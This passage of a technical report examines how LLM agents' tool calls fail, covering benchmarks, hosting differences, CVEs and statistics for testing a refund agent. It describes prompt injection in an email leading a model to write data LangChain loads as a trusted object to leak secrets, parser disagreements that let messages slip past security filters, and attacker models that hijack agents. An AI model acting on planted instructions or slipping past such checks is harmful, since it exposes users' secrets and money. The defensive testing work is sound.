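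These percentages describe a collection of known failures and don't measure how often an agent fails. A mistake that occurs in 20 programs counts 20 times, whether it affects every task or one in a thousand. The sample also leans towards young projects, since 63% of the programs were less than a year old. Commercial products may have better checks.

The search across programs uncovered failures that no user had reported, which partly makes up for the gaps in bug reports. But Shao and colleagues could search only for kinds of mistakes that somebody had already reported, so this method will miss an adapter that changes refund amounts in a way nobody has ever noticed.

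Shao and colleagues also wrote a checker that analyzes an agent's source code and warns where a check seems to be missing. On 20 further programs with 112 known defects, it reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real and 64 were false alarms. It found every schema mismatch and every adapter error in that sample, because the missing check usually belongs beside the code that parses or rewrites the call.

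### What a bug report proves

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used bug reports to decide which failures to test. *AgentRobustBench* disturbs tool-calling tasks in 22 ways, and they tied each to a published study or to a GitHub issue they had checked by hand. In one issue, a user's typo ended up in a tool's name, and the LlamaIndex framework crashed when it looked for that tool. In another, two MCP servers offered tools with the same name, which froze OpenAI's agent SDK. LangChain set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow tool.

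Such an issue shows that the failure happened to someone, and the benchmark measures how well models cope when it does. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, nearly all open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading tool descriptions lowered it by roughly 40%. Temporary tool errors, including malformed JSON and a parameter that the tool no longer accepted, lowered it by roughly 30%.

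The benchmark caused the error in every trial, so none of these figures is a failure rate for deployed agents. A model that handles malformed JSON badly will still do little damage if a tool returns it only once in 10,000 calls.

The three issues above involve a crash, a freeze and an endless wait, which are obvious to users and so get reported. A customer who receives $2 instead of $25 may complain to the shop, but is unlikely to open an issue with the framework's developers.

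### Schemas from real users

Usage records include successful calls, so unlike bug reports they can be used to calculate a failure rate. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) presents 93,695 such records from a library that extracts structured data from web pages. Each contains the page's text, the user's prompt and schema, and the model's response. The library sent these records to its developers in mid-2025 unless users opted out.

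In the full set of about nine million records, 93% of responses fitted their schema. That figure depends heavily on a few users, since two schemas for Chinese shopping sites account for nearly five million of the records. Brach and colleagues therefore kept at most five examples of each schema, and 96.5% of the responses in the published set are valid. Even so, at least half of the published set comes from one template for the contents of books. Some of the invalid responses aren't model errors, because the library had fetched an error page or a CAPTCHA instead of the page the user wanted.

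GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the responses. They matched the schema about 98% of the time at ordinary nesting depths but only 20% when the schema had seven or more levels. Newer models do much better. Brach and colleagues gave 2,761 tasks from a related test set to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using each provider's structured-output mode with its strict setting off. GPT-5.6 matched the schema in 98.8% of all cases and 98.0% of those with seven or more levels.

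Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well, at 98.3%, but its provider often refused to apply the schema. The table groups the tasks by a complexity score that combines the schema's depth, number of fields and similar measures. The median schema in the published dataset scores 131.

| Complexity score | GPT-5.6: output fits schema | Claude Sonnet 4.6: schemas accepted or rejected | Of these, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
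| Up to 50 | 99.6% | 221 | 4.5% |
| 50–100 | 99.2% | 387 | 4.1% |
| 100–200 | 99.1% | 400 | 8.0% |
| 200–500 | 97.7% | 186 | 46% |
| 500–1,000 | 95.7% | 75 | 96% |
| Over 1,000 | 84.4% | 32 | 91% |

Rejections become common at a score of about 200, and above 500 the provider accepts hardly any schemas. The top group contains only 32 calls, so the small drop from 96% to 91% is not meaningful. The provider rejected 132 schemas because they were too large or couldn't be compiled within its limits, and 89 because of how they used `additionalProperties`. Both causes match the restrictions in Anthropic's documentation. Only two of GPT-5.6's calls failed because of an invalid schema.

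The counts exclude 1,459 calls that the provider turned away because Brach and colleagues, sending 16 requests at a time, exceeded a limit of 20 schema compilations per minute. An earlier report of the same run counted these calls as schema rejections and gave a rejection rate of 62%. The corrected rate is 18.8% of the calls in which the provider accepted or rejected the schema.

A rejected schema produces a visible error, and it may not stop the work. Whenever the provider refused a request, the test software retried it in a mode that requires JSON but enforces no schema. In the most complex group, where the provider had rejected 29 of the 32 schemas, all 32 of Claude's outputs still fitted their schemas. This fallback seems reasonable for a strong model, as long as the developer's own code validates the result.

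The records also include schema-valid outputs with wrong values. Brach and colleagues took 100 schema-valid outputs from GPT-5-nano and compared every value with the source page by hand. They changed 272 of the 858 values, or 31.7%. The true error rate is probably somewhat lower, because they also replaced accurate paraphrases with the page's exact words. But they worked from the model's drafts, so they could easily have missed plausible mistakes. The result is consistent with the benchmarks, and these schemas came from real users.

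### The same model on different hosts

A developer who picks an open-weight model also has to pick a company to run it, and this choice can matter as much as the schema. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so many companies sell access to the same model. After complaints about unreliable tool calls, Moonshot sent about 4,000 test requests to each of these hosts and checked the resulting tool calls against their schemas. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives the results for two models on 15 November 2025. This table shows the services that it tested with both:

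| Service | Kimi K2 Thinking: valid calls | Kimi K2 0905: valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| NovitaAI | 96.5% | 100% |
| AtlasCloud | 95.7% | 72.4% |
| SGLang (open-source engine) | 95.5% | 73.1% |
| vLLM (open-source engine) | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Chutes | 83.1% | 96.7% |

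On some hosts, more than a quarter of the calls to one model broke the schema, while on others none did. The ranking of hosts also changed between models. DeepInfra was perfect with K2 0905 but well below average with K2 Thinking, while AtlasCloud did far better with K2 Thinking. A host's good result with one model is therefore weak evidence that it will do well with another.

Constrained decoding probably explains much of the gap, and Moonshot advises hosts to add it. The way the host prepares the prompt also contributes. Every earlier tool call in a Kimi K2 conversation should have an identifier in a particular form, and a malformed one can lead the model to write another that the host's parser can't read. Moonshot's service corrects these identifiers before the model processes them. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a similar gap. Moonshot's service made thousands of calls without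 a schema error, but a first attempt to run the same model on vLLM went badly wrong.

A host can also return valid calls at the wrong moments. Moonshot measured how closely each host matched Moonshot's own service in deciding when to call a tool. Groq's tool calls with K2 0905 were all valid, but its agreement score was 69.5%, below the 80% Moonshot considers acceptable. With K2 Thinking, Chutes called a tool in 3,657 responses, compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's service. At the shop, an agent that calls tools too readily might issue a refund when it should have asked the customer a question. Small differences in this score mean little, since the models are partly random and repeated runs of K2 Thinking on Moonshot's own service agreed only 76% of the time.

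The validity figures may also omit failed calls, because they cover only responses that the host labels as tool calls. In the forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a Groq staff member explained that Groq's software now returns an error when the model tries to call a tool and fails. That is the right behaviour, but the failed attempt doesn't count as a tool call, so a host could score 100% for validity while many of its calls fail.

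Moonshot's results call for some caution because it competes with the hosts it tested. It has published the software and half of the test requests, so a host can check its own score. Moonshot's own perfect result also applies only to schemas that its service accepts. In *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, a developer of the coding agent Kilo Code complains that the service rejected tools with the types `boolean` and `null`, both ordinary JSON Schema types.

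The figures are more than a year old, and hosts may have fixed their software since. But the general problem persisted in 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 with a broader set of tests. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls the differences between the company's own service and other hosts "widespread" and traces many odd benchmark results to wrong generation settings. A team that moves to a cheaper host should therefore repeat its tool-call tests, even though the model's name hasn't changed.

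### A reserved key in LangChain

Security advisories come from people who deliberately look for faults, so advisories can reveal flaws that never caused a visible error. An advisory describes a flaw in released software, the affected versions and the fix. It proves that the failure is possible but does not measure how often it occurs, much as the survey of public MCP schemas counted opportunities for disagreement rather than actual disagreements. Its severity score, on a scale up to 10, reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much harm would follow.

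OWASP, a foundation that catalogues security risks in software, has a category called *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* for software that passes a model's output to other components without enough validation or cleaning. It treats excessive trust in the output's accuracy as a separate problem, and a valid refund for the wrong amount falls mainly under that one. The security company Cyata (2025) found a clear case of improper output handling in the LangChain framework. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-68664 in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, with a severity of 9.3.

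The flaw concerns how LangChain saves objects. A program can't store an object from its memory directly, so it writes the object out as text and rebuilds it later. The text has to record which parts were special objects and which were plain data. Many programs use a reserved key for this. Suppose an invented framework saves one of its own messages like this:

```json
{"_kind": "message", "text": "Your refund is on its way"}
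```

When the framework loads this text, it sees `_kind` and builds a message object. Now suppose the model has described the customer's lamp in a free-form field and happened to choose the same key:

```json
{"_kind": "lamp", "colour": "green"}
```

This is plain data, but the loader can't tell, and it tries to build an object of the kind "lamp". The framework can prevent the confusion when it saves the data, by wrapping anything that contains the reserved key:

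```json
{"_plain": {"_kind": "lamp", "colour": "green"}}
```

The loader then removes the wrapper and returns the description unchanged. This is a form of escaping, like putting a backslash before a quotation mark in a JSON string.

LangChain uses the reserved key `lc` to mark its own saved objects, but its saving functions didn't escape ordinary data that contained the key. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), the project's own advisory, describes the most common attack route. A model's response in LangChain includes free-form fields for extra information, and prompt injection can influence their contents. Several ordinary features, including one that streams an agent's progress to the user's screen, save and reload these fields. A prompt injection in a stranger's email could therefore cause the model to write data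 that LangChain later loads as one of its own trusted objects.

This field injection is unusually serious because the injected field changes the data's type. One type of LangChain object stands for a secret, such as a password or an API key, and by default the loader could fill in its value from the server's environment variables. The loader could also create other objects, though only from packages that LangChain trusted. Some of those objects act as soon as they are created, for example by contacting another server. Cyata found that an attacker could use such an object to send a secret out without seeing the agent's replies.

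Cyata suspected that loading alone might also let an attacker run code, but could not confirm it. Code could run if the application then used a template from the loaded object.

Closing the schema of the refund tool would not have helped, since the dangerous data was in fields that the framework attaches to every response and not in the tool's arguments. The fix had to come from LangChain. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of its core package add the missing escape and change three defaults:

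| | Before | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data with the reserved key | Saved as it is | Escaped, so that it loads as plain data |
| Filling in secrets from the environment | On by default | Off by default |
| Objects the loader may create | Any savable object from the trusted packages | By default, only listed objects from the core package |
| Templates in the Jinja2 format, which can run code | Allowed | Blocked by default |

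The escape removes the cause. The new defaults limit the harm if somebody finds another way to inject an object, or if an application loads text from an untrusted source. A developer who restores the old settings loses that protection.

The advisory lists 12 ways an application could be vulnerable, including through message histories, caches and stored documents. Cyata reports that LangChain was downloaded about 98 million times in one month, but this figure doesn't measure how many applications were at risk, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and only applications that used an affected feature were vulnerable. Cyata sells tools for securing agents, so it has a reason to stress the scale of the danger.

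Cyata also explains that the flaw lasted two and a half years in a widely read codebase because reviewers tend to examine the code that loads data, where the damage happens, while the mistake was a missing step in the code that saves it. LangChain's JavaScript version lacked the same step. OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025) records the JavaScript flaw as CVE-2025-68665, with a severity of 8.6.

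### Parser disagreement in released software

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz showed in the laboratory that two parsers can read the same tool call differently. Advisories from 2026 document this fault in software that developers were already using.

The official MCP SDK for the Go language is a library for writing MCP clients and servers. Every MCP message has fields such as `method`, which names the requested operation, and the underlying standard requires programs to match field names exactly. CVE Program's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) explains that the SDK used Go's standard parser, which ignores letter case and so also accepted `Method` and `METHOD`. Docker's *CVE-2026-27896* adds that the parser treated two unusual characters as ordinary letters, so it read `paramſ`, spelled with the old long s, as `params`.

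A security filter in front of the server might look only for the exact name `method`. If a hostile program sends `Method` instead, the filter finds no operation to check, but the server still carries out the operation. The flaw has a severity score of 7.0, and the CVE Program classes it as an interpretation conflict. Software that used the SDK inherited the flaw, and by September 2026 the record listed Red Hat packages in four products as affected.

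The SDK's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.1 by switching to a different parser, which had a related fault. The new parser ignored an invisible null character at the end of a field name (GitHub, 2026). If a message contained `method` twice, once with the invisible character and once without, the SDK treated the two as one field and kept the last value, whereas a strict program would read them as different fields. The second value could therefore override the intended message.

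OSV's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* gives the new flaw a severity of 8.2, higher than the flaw the switch was meant to fix. According to Go's vulnerability database, version 1.4.1 fixed the new flaw. Replacing a parser is not enough by itself, so a team that does so should run the same awkward inputs through the old parser, the new one and every program that reads the same messages.

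Envoy AI Gateway, which passes messages between agents and MCP servers, used a lenient parser. GitLab's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026), a May advisory, reports that differences in parsing caused the gateway to alter messages, which could defeat security checks in a system with several layers. The gateway accepted names in the wrong case, which GitHub notes are ignored by programs that follow the standard. A check placed before the gateway could therefore approve one message while the server behind it received another. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44916* (2026) rates the flaw 6.3 (medium).

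These problems can occur without a language model, as a 2017 flaw in the database CouchDB shows. Apache CouchDB (2017) disclosed that it used two JSON parsers, one written in Erlang and one in JavaScript, which handled repeated keys differently. Each user record has a `roles` field that determines whether the user is an administrator, and an attacker could create a record that contained this field twice. According to Arch Linux's *CVE-2017-12635 log*, the database used the second copy to check whether the new record was allowed, and the first to check what the user could do later. An ordinary user could therefore become an administrator by putting an administrator's role in the first copy and a harmless value in the second. Together with another flaw, this let the attacker run commands on the server.

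CouchDB's guard and executor were parts of one product, so having a single team in charge doesn't guarantee that both read the same object.

The MCP flaws fit OWASP's category less well than the LangChain flaw does. They belong in it when the message carries a model's tool call and a gateway forwards the message without interpreting it the way the server will. But a hostile program can send a misspelled field without any model, and such a program is the more likely attacker, since none of the ten models in the parser tests wrote a repeated or disguised key into a tool call.

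### Evidence of real attacks

For the LangChain flaw, the advisory and Cyata's account explain how an attack would work but report no actual attack. For the first flaw in the MCP Go SDK, the CVE record includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on 26 February 2026, the day the flaw became public, so it does not cover the months since. GitLab's advisory for Envoy describes a possible bypass of security controls but no actual incident.

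The evidence for CouchDB is stronger, although it lacks detail. Cybersecurity Help's *Permissions, Privileges, and Access Controls in CouchDB* (2019) lists a public exploit, and its severity code indicates that attackers have used the flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) labels the flaw as known to be exploited. Neither entry identifies a victim or describes an attack, but someone has probably tried the published method, since it gives an attacker administrator access to the database.

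The lack of documented attacks on the newer flaws is only mildly reassuring, because such attacks would be hard to detect. In LangChain, an attacker would steal a secret during the routine loading of a message. When two parsers disagree, the guard logs only the harmless interpretation.

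## How to measure conformance failures in a working system

Such failures can be absent from ordinary logs, so the owner of an agent has to look for them deliberately. The shop could test a copy of its refund agent that has the same model, prompt, gateway, guard and executor as the real one. The copy would work on invented orders, and its payment service would record payments without moving money.

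### Four records for every call

For each call, the shop stores four things under one ID: the raw text the model wrote, the object each component read, the action that ran, and the state of the account afterwards. A refund with a repeated amount would leave this record:

```json
{"call": "t-0412",
 "raw_text": "{\"order_id\": \"A-1047\", \"amount\": 25, \"amount\": 250}",
 "read": {"guard":    {"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 25},
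          "executor": {"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 250}},
 "action": "pay 250 on A-1047",
 "state": {"A-1047": {"refunded": 250}}}
```

The client SDK and the agent framework also parse the arguments, as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out, so they need entries too. Each component should log its object after filling in defaults, because it acts on that version. The shop has to save the raw text before anything repairs it. If an API returns only a parsed object, the shop should mark the raw text as missing. The state needs its own entry because an executor can report a payment that never went through, or pay twice.

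Grading only an agent's answers can miss a failure to use its tools. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that extracts values from datasheets. With a Qwen model, it gave the right values without making any tool calls, and only the record of tool calls revealed this. The developers had enforced a schema on the final answer, but that model's server applied the schema's mask from the first token, which blocked the token that begins a tool call.

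### Seven rates

| Rate | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Parse failure | A strict parser rejects the raw text | First attempts at a call |
| Schema violation | The object breaks the shop's own schema | First attempts that parse |
| Undeclared field | The object has a field that the schema doesn't mention | First attempts that parse |
| Wrong value | A declared field differs from the right answer | Schema-valid calls |
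| Reader disagreement | Two components hold different objects | Calls that at least two components accepted |
| Silent failure | The executor reports success, but the account doesn't match the call | Reported successes |
| Harm done | The shop or a customer ends up with the wrong amount of money | All requests |

One call can count towards several rates, so the rates can't be added to get a total. For example, the refund in the record above counts both as a reader disagreement and as harm.

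Wrong values need a separate error rate because they can outnumber errors of form. *Agent Seer* (2026) presents software that generates test scenarios for agents. Of 360 scenarios with faulty arguments, 223 had an inaccurate value as their worst fault, 31 had a wrong type and 11 had a wrong field name. Only 42% of all scenarios had perfect arguments, so a team that lets a model write its test cases should check the expected values by hand.

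*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping measures of different failures separate and setting a minimum acceptable result before the test. An average could hide a rise in wrong payments if parse failures, which a retry often fixes, fell at the same time. The paper also recommends counting the forbidden actions that a guard blocked. A blocked $250 refund costs the shop nothing, but a weaker guard would have let it through.

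The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, even if the new one is more capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### The test requests

Someone has to write down the right outcome of every test request before the agent sees it:

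| Kind of request | Example | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The lamp from order A-1047 arrived broken | $25 on A-1047 |
| Long text | The same complaint at the end of a 3,000-word email | $25 on A-1047 |
| Quotation marks | The same complaint, adding that the box said "fragile" | $25 on A-1047 |
| Another script | The same complaint in Arabic | $25 on A-1047 |
| Missing fact | The lamp broke, but the customer gives no order number | A question and no refund |
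| Conflicting instructions | The customer asks for $250 but says that only the lamp broke | $25, or a question |
| Hostile content | The ordinary complaint with a marker planted in it | $25 on A-1047 |

The shop should report results for the rare but legitimate requests separately. If they make up 2% of the test, an agent can fail every one of them and still score 98%. Models rarely write repeated or misspelled keys, so the shop should also send JSON with problems like these directly to each component, as in the differential tests of parsers.

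A hostile test email should include a harmless, unmistakable detail, such as a refund of $31.07 when no item in the order has that price. If this amount appears in a tool call, it almost certainly came from the email. Some of the emails should contain false statements instead of instructions, because a model that resists one may accept the other.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) also uses harmless goals. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutor, and the planted text is meant to make the agent log a blood pressure reading. A model may refuse to steal because it recognizes theft, so a harmless goal is a better test of whether it follows planted instructions at all. For the same reason, the shop's marker may succeed more often than an obvious fraud would.

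Each hostile email needs a clean control, the same email with an innocuous sentence in place of the marker. The agent handles both versions under the same settings, as in Gurram's paired runs. If, out of 200 pairs, the agent makes an error on only the hostile version in 18 and on only the clean version in 4, the hostile text has added a net 14 errors, or 7 percentage points.

### What 300 clean trials prove

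If the shop runs 300 different ordinary requests and none causes harm, it can rule out harm rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, assuming the trials are independent. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% when p is 1% and smaller at higher rates. The shop can't rule out a rate just below 1%, which would mean nearly ten wrong payments in every 1,000 requests.

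*CORE-RL* (2026) gives the general formula for the highest rate that N clean trials leave open, where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong:

```
p_max = 1 − δ^(1/N)

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%
```

A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. Showing an improvement is harder than showing a limit. If an update is meant to halve a 1% failure rate, the shop needs 458 clean trials before the result is ten times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur adds that the arithmetic deals only with chance. The test requests must also resemble those real customers send.

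Small rates add up over a long task. If each of 50 independent calls has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is:

```
1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%
```

If each call has an independent 1% chance of failing, a refund that takes five calls has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one failure. Failures in real agents are often not independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes the same point about repeated runs. In an extreme case, one task in 100 fails at every call and the others never fail. The rate per call is still 1%, but only 1% of tasks contain a failure.

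The shop can avoid this uncertainty by testing whole tasks. To show from single calls that fewer than 1% of 50-call tasks fail, it would need to establish a failure rate below 0.02% per call, which takes about 15,000 clean calls. Three hundred clean tasks contain the same number of calls, but they support the 1% limit whether or not the calls within a task are independent.

### Why repeats of one request add little

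Running one request 300 times shows how reliably the agent handles that request, but almost nothing about how it will handle the next customer's. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so the later runs mostly repeated the first result.

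The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if runs of the same problem are no more alike than runs of different problems, and 1 if they always agree. When a team runs N requests R times each, the results are worth roughly this many independent trials:

```
n = N × R / (1 + (R − 1) × ρ)
```

Zhou and colleagues measured a median ρ of 0.744. At that value, 30 refund requests with ten runs each give as much information as 39 independent trials, not 300, so seeing no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 7% instead of 1%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.304 and 0.774, depending on the model, on GAIA, a benchmark of agent tasks. At 0.304, the limit would be about 4%. These limits are rough, because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average and the refund agent's own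 correlation is unknown.

The shop should therefore use most of its test runs on different requests. Emails that differ only in the order number are nearly repeats, so they don't help much. It's still worthwhile to run each request two or three times to estimate the correlation. For larger tests, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calculates uncertainty separately for scenarios, tasks and repeated runs.

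### Why an attacker's success is not a failure rate

The calculation for ordinary requests doesn't apply to hostile ones, because attackers don't choose their emails at random. An attacker who fails can reword the email and try again, and may need to succeed only once.

A clean result can be misleading, and a success rate for attacks means little unless the team also reports who attacked and how many attempts they had. Kurakin and colleagues had AI models attack other models in 100 scenarios. When three weaker models ran the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each. The formula for clean trials would put its failure rate below 3%. But when a stronger model ran the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in only 87 scenarios, and in only 66 when the attacker had the full 320 attempts. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, so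 a deployed product may do better.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw the same effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that attacks written for that model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. In another test with five malicious tasks, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some tasks must have been harder than the average indicates. CAISI suggests reporting each task separately, partly because a stolen file does more harm than an unwanted email.

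The number of attempts that a clean test covers also depends on how much progress an attacker keeps after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for AI agents that attempt a dangerous task in several steps. Suppose a task has four steps, and an agent has failed all ten trials of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record bounds its chance of completing the task at 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only ten attempts. The shop's attackers may also gain from continuing a failed conversation, so its tests should allow this if the real agent does.

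### Checking the traces

A trace is the full log of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Ordinary code can compute most of the seven rates from it. A parser and a validator find parse failures, schema violations and undeclared fields, and comparing the logged objects reveals reader disagreements. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time. Finding wrong values also requires a correct outcome that someone wrote down for the test.

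Real requests come without one, but code can still check invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout a trace. Four would be useful for the refund agent:

- The refunds on an order never exceed its price.
- The order belongs to the customer who asked for the refund.
- Every payment matches a call that the guard approved.
- The amount in the message to the customer equals the amount paid.

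Gurram's validator checked similar conditions. SilentProbe's three-call comparison can test a search service even when nobody knows the right answers. Invariants can also reveal required calls that an agent skipped. In *MANTRA* (2026), which checks traces against fixed rules, skipped calls accounted for 76% of failures and calls in the wrong order for 2%. A schema validator can't detect a skipped call because there is no object to check.

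Some rules exist only in prose, such as an instruction not to give customers subjective advice. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex to check these rules. It uses one model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and then judge whether the trace follows them. In a test on 424 traces from simulated customer service, AgentPex found a broken rule in 48 of the 58 traces (83%) where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had achieved a perfect outcome.

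Many of these violations did no harm. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Others could matter more, as when an agent cancelled two bookings and never checked that the cancellations had worked.

AgentPex is much less reliable at detecting failed tasks. Sharma and colleagues tested whether its score for following output rules could separate failed traces from successful ones. Given one of each, AgentPex scored the failed trace lower about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At one threshold, it flagged 48% of the failures. The score is meant to detect broken rules, though, and all 13 violations that people checked by hand were real. If the shop relied on a judge that detects 48% of failures, 300 traces without a flag would support an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate, not 1%.

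AgentPex also checks whether the arguments of a call appear in the conversation, and all three models it tested scored at least 98 out of 100. The check catches values that the model invented, but not values that an attacker planted. The $31.07 would pass because it appears in the attacker's email, which is part of the conversation.

Model judges do better when software first organizes the trace for them. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, present AgentScope, which turns a trace into a graph of steps and checks invariants for ten types of failure. A model makes the judgments that plain code can't. The main test used 303 traces into which the researchers had inserted a failure. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the results were:

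| Method | Found the exact failing step | Named the type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads the whole trace | 2–4% | 18–21% |
| AgentScope | 28–31% | 42–46% |

AgentScope is a large improvement, but it still missed the exact step more than two thirds of the time. On an older dataset, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 did no better than a simpler judge that reads one step at a time. Bi and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's labels, which usually mark the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one. Every trace in both datasets had failed, so these figures don't show how well AgentScope tells failures from successes.

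Repeated ratings from the same judge can't replace a better judge. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were worth between one and two independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. The shop should check conformance with code wherever it can, keep model judges for the prose rules, and have people review a sample of traces that includes some the judge passed. AgentPex takes over two minutes per trace, which is fine for a nightly review but too slow for approving refunds while customers wait.

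### Retries, refusals and missing results

A low failure rate may only mean that the failures have dropped out of the count. Here is an invented set of results for 1,000 requests that should each have led to a call. Some of them needed a rarely used tool whose schema the provider doesn't accept:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Valid call at the first attempt | 900 |
| Invalid call, then a valid one after a retry or repair | 45 |
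| Invalid call that never became valid | 5 |
| Refusal by the model | 30 |
| No call because the provider rejected the schema | 20 |

A dashboard that counts only the final version of each call shows 5 failures in 950 calls (0.5%). But 50 of those calls (5.3%) were invalid at the first attempt, and 55 of the 1,000 requests (5.5%) ended without a usable call.

The 45 rescued calls need their own line because they depend on the repair software as well as the model. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compares two ways of scoring the same runs. The strict method rejects invalid calls, and the lenient one executes each as the valid call it seems to stand for. In a test that merged several tools into one, the lenient method raised Qwen3-30B's success rate by 69 percentage points. In another test with a different model, it did 13 points worse than rejecting the call and letting the model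 retry. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the team states how it handles invalid calls.

Refusals and rejected schemas produce no invalid JSON, so a system that refused everything would have a schema-violation rate of zero. Some refusals are correct, such as when a customer asks for a refund on somebody else's order, which is another reason to write down the correct outcome beforehand. A wrong refusal leaves a customer without money that the shop owes, and it counts as harm if nobody corrects it.

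The scoring software can lose results too. Sharma and colleagues started with 450 traces and kept 424, because the model judges returned incomplete responses for the rest. Even this small loss could bias a result if long or confused traces are harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues counted any response without usable code as a failure. When one model gave no response to five requests on a problem, they dropped that problem for every model and reported that this changed pass rates by at most 0.72 percentage points.

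The shop can also calculate each rate twice, counting the missing results first as successes and then as failures. If 294 of 300 trials show no harm and the other six left no usable record, the harm rate in the sample is between 0% and 2%, and the shop can't claim the 1% limit.
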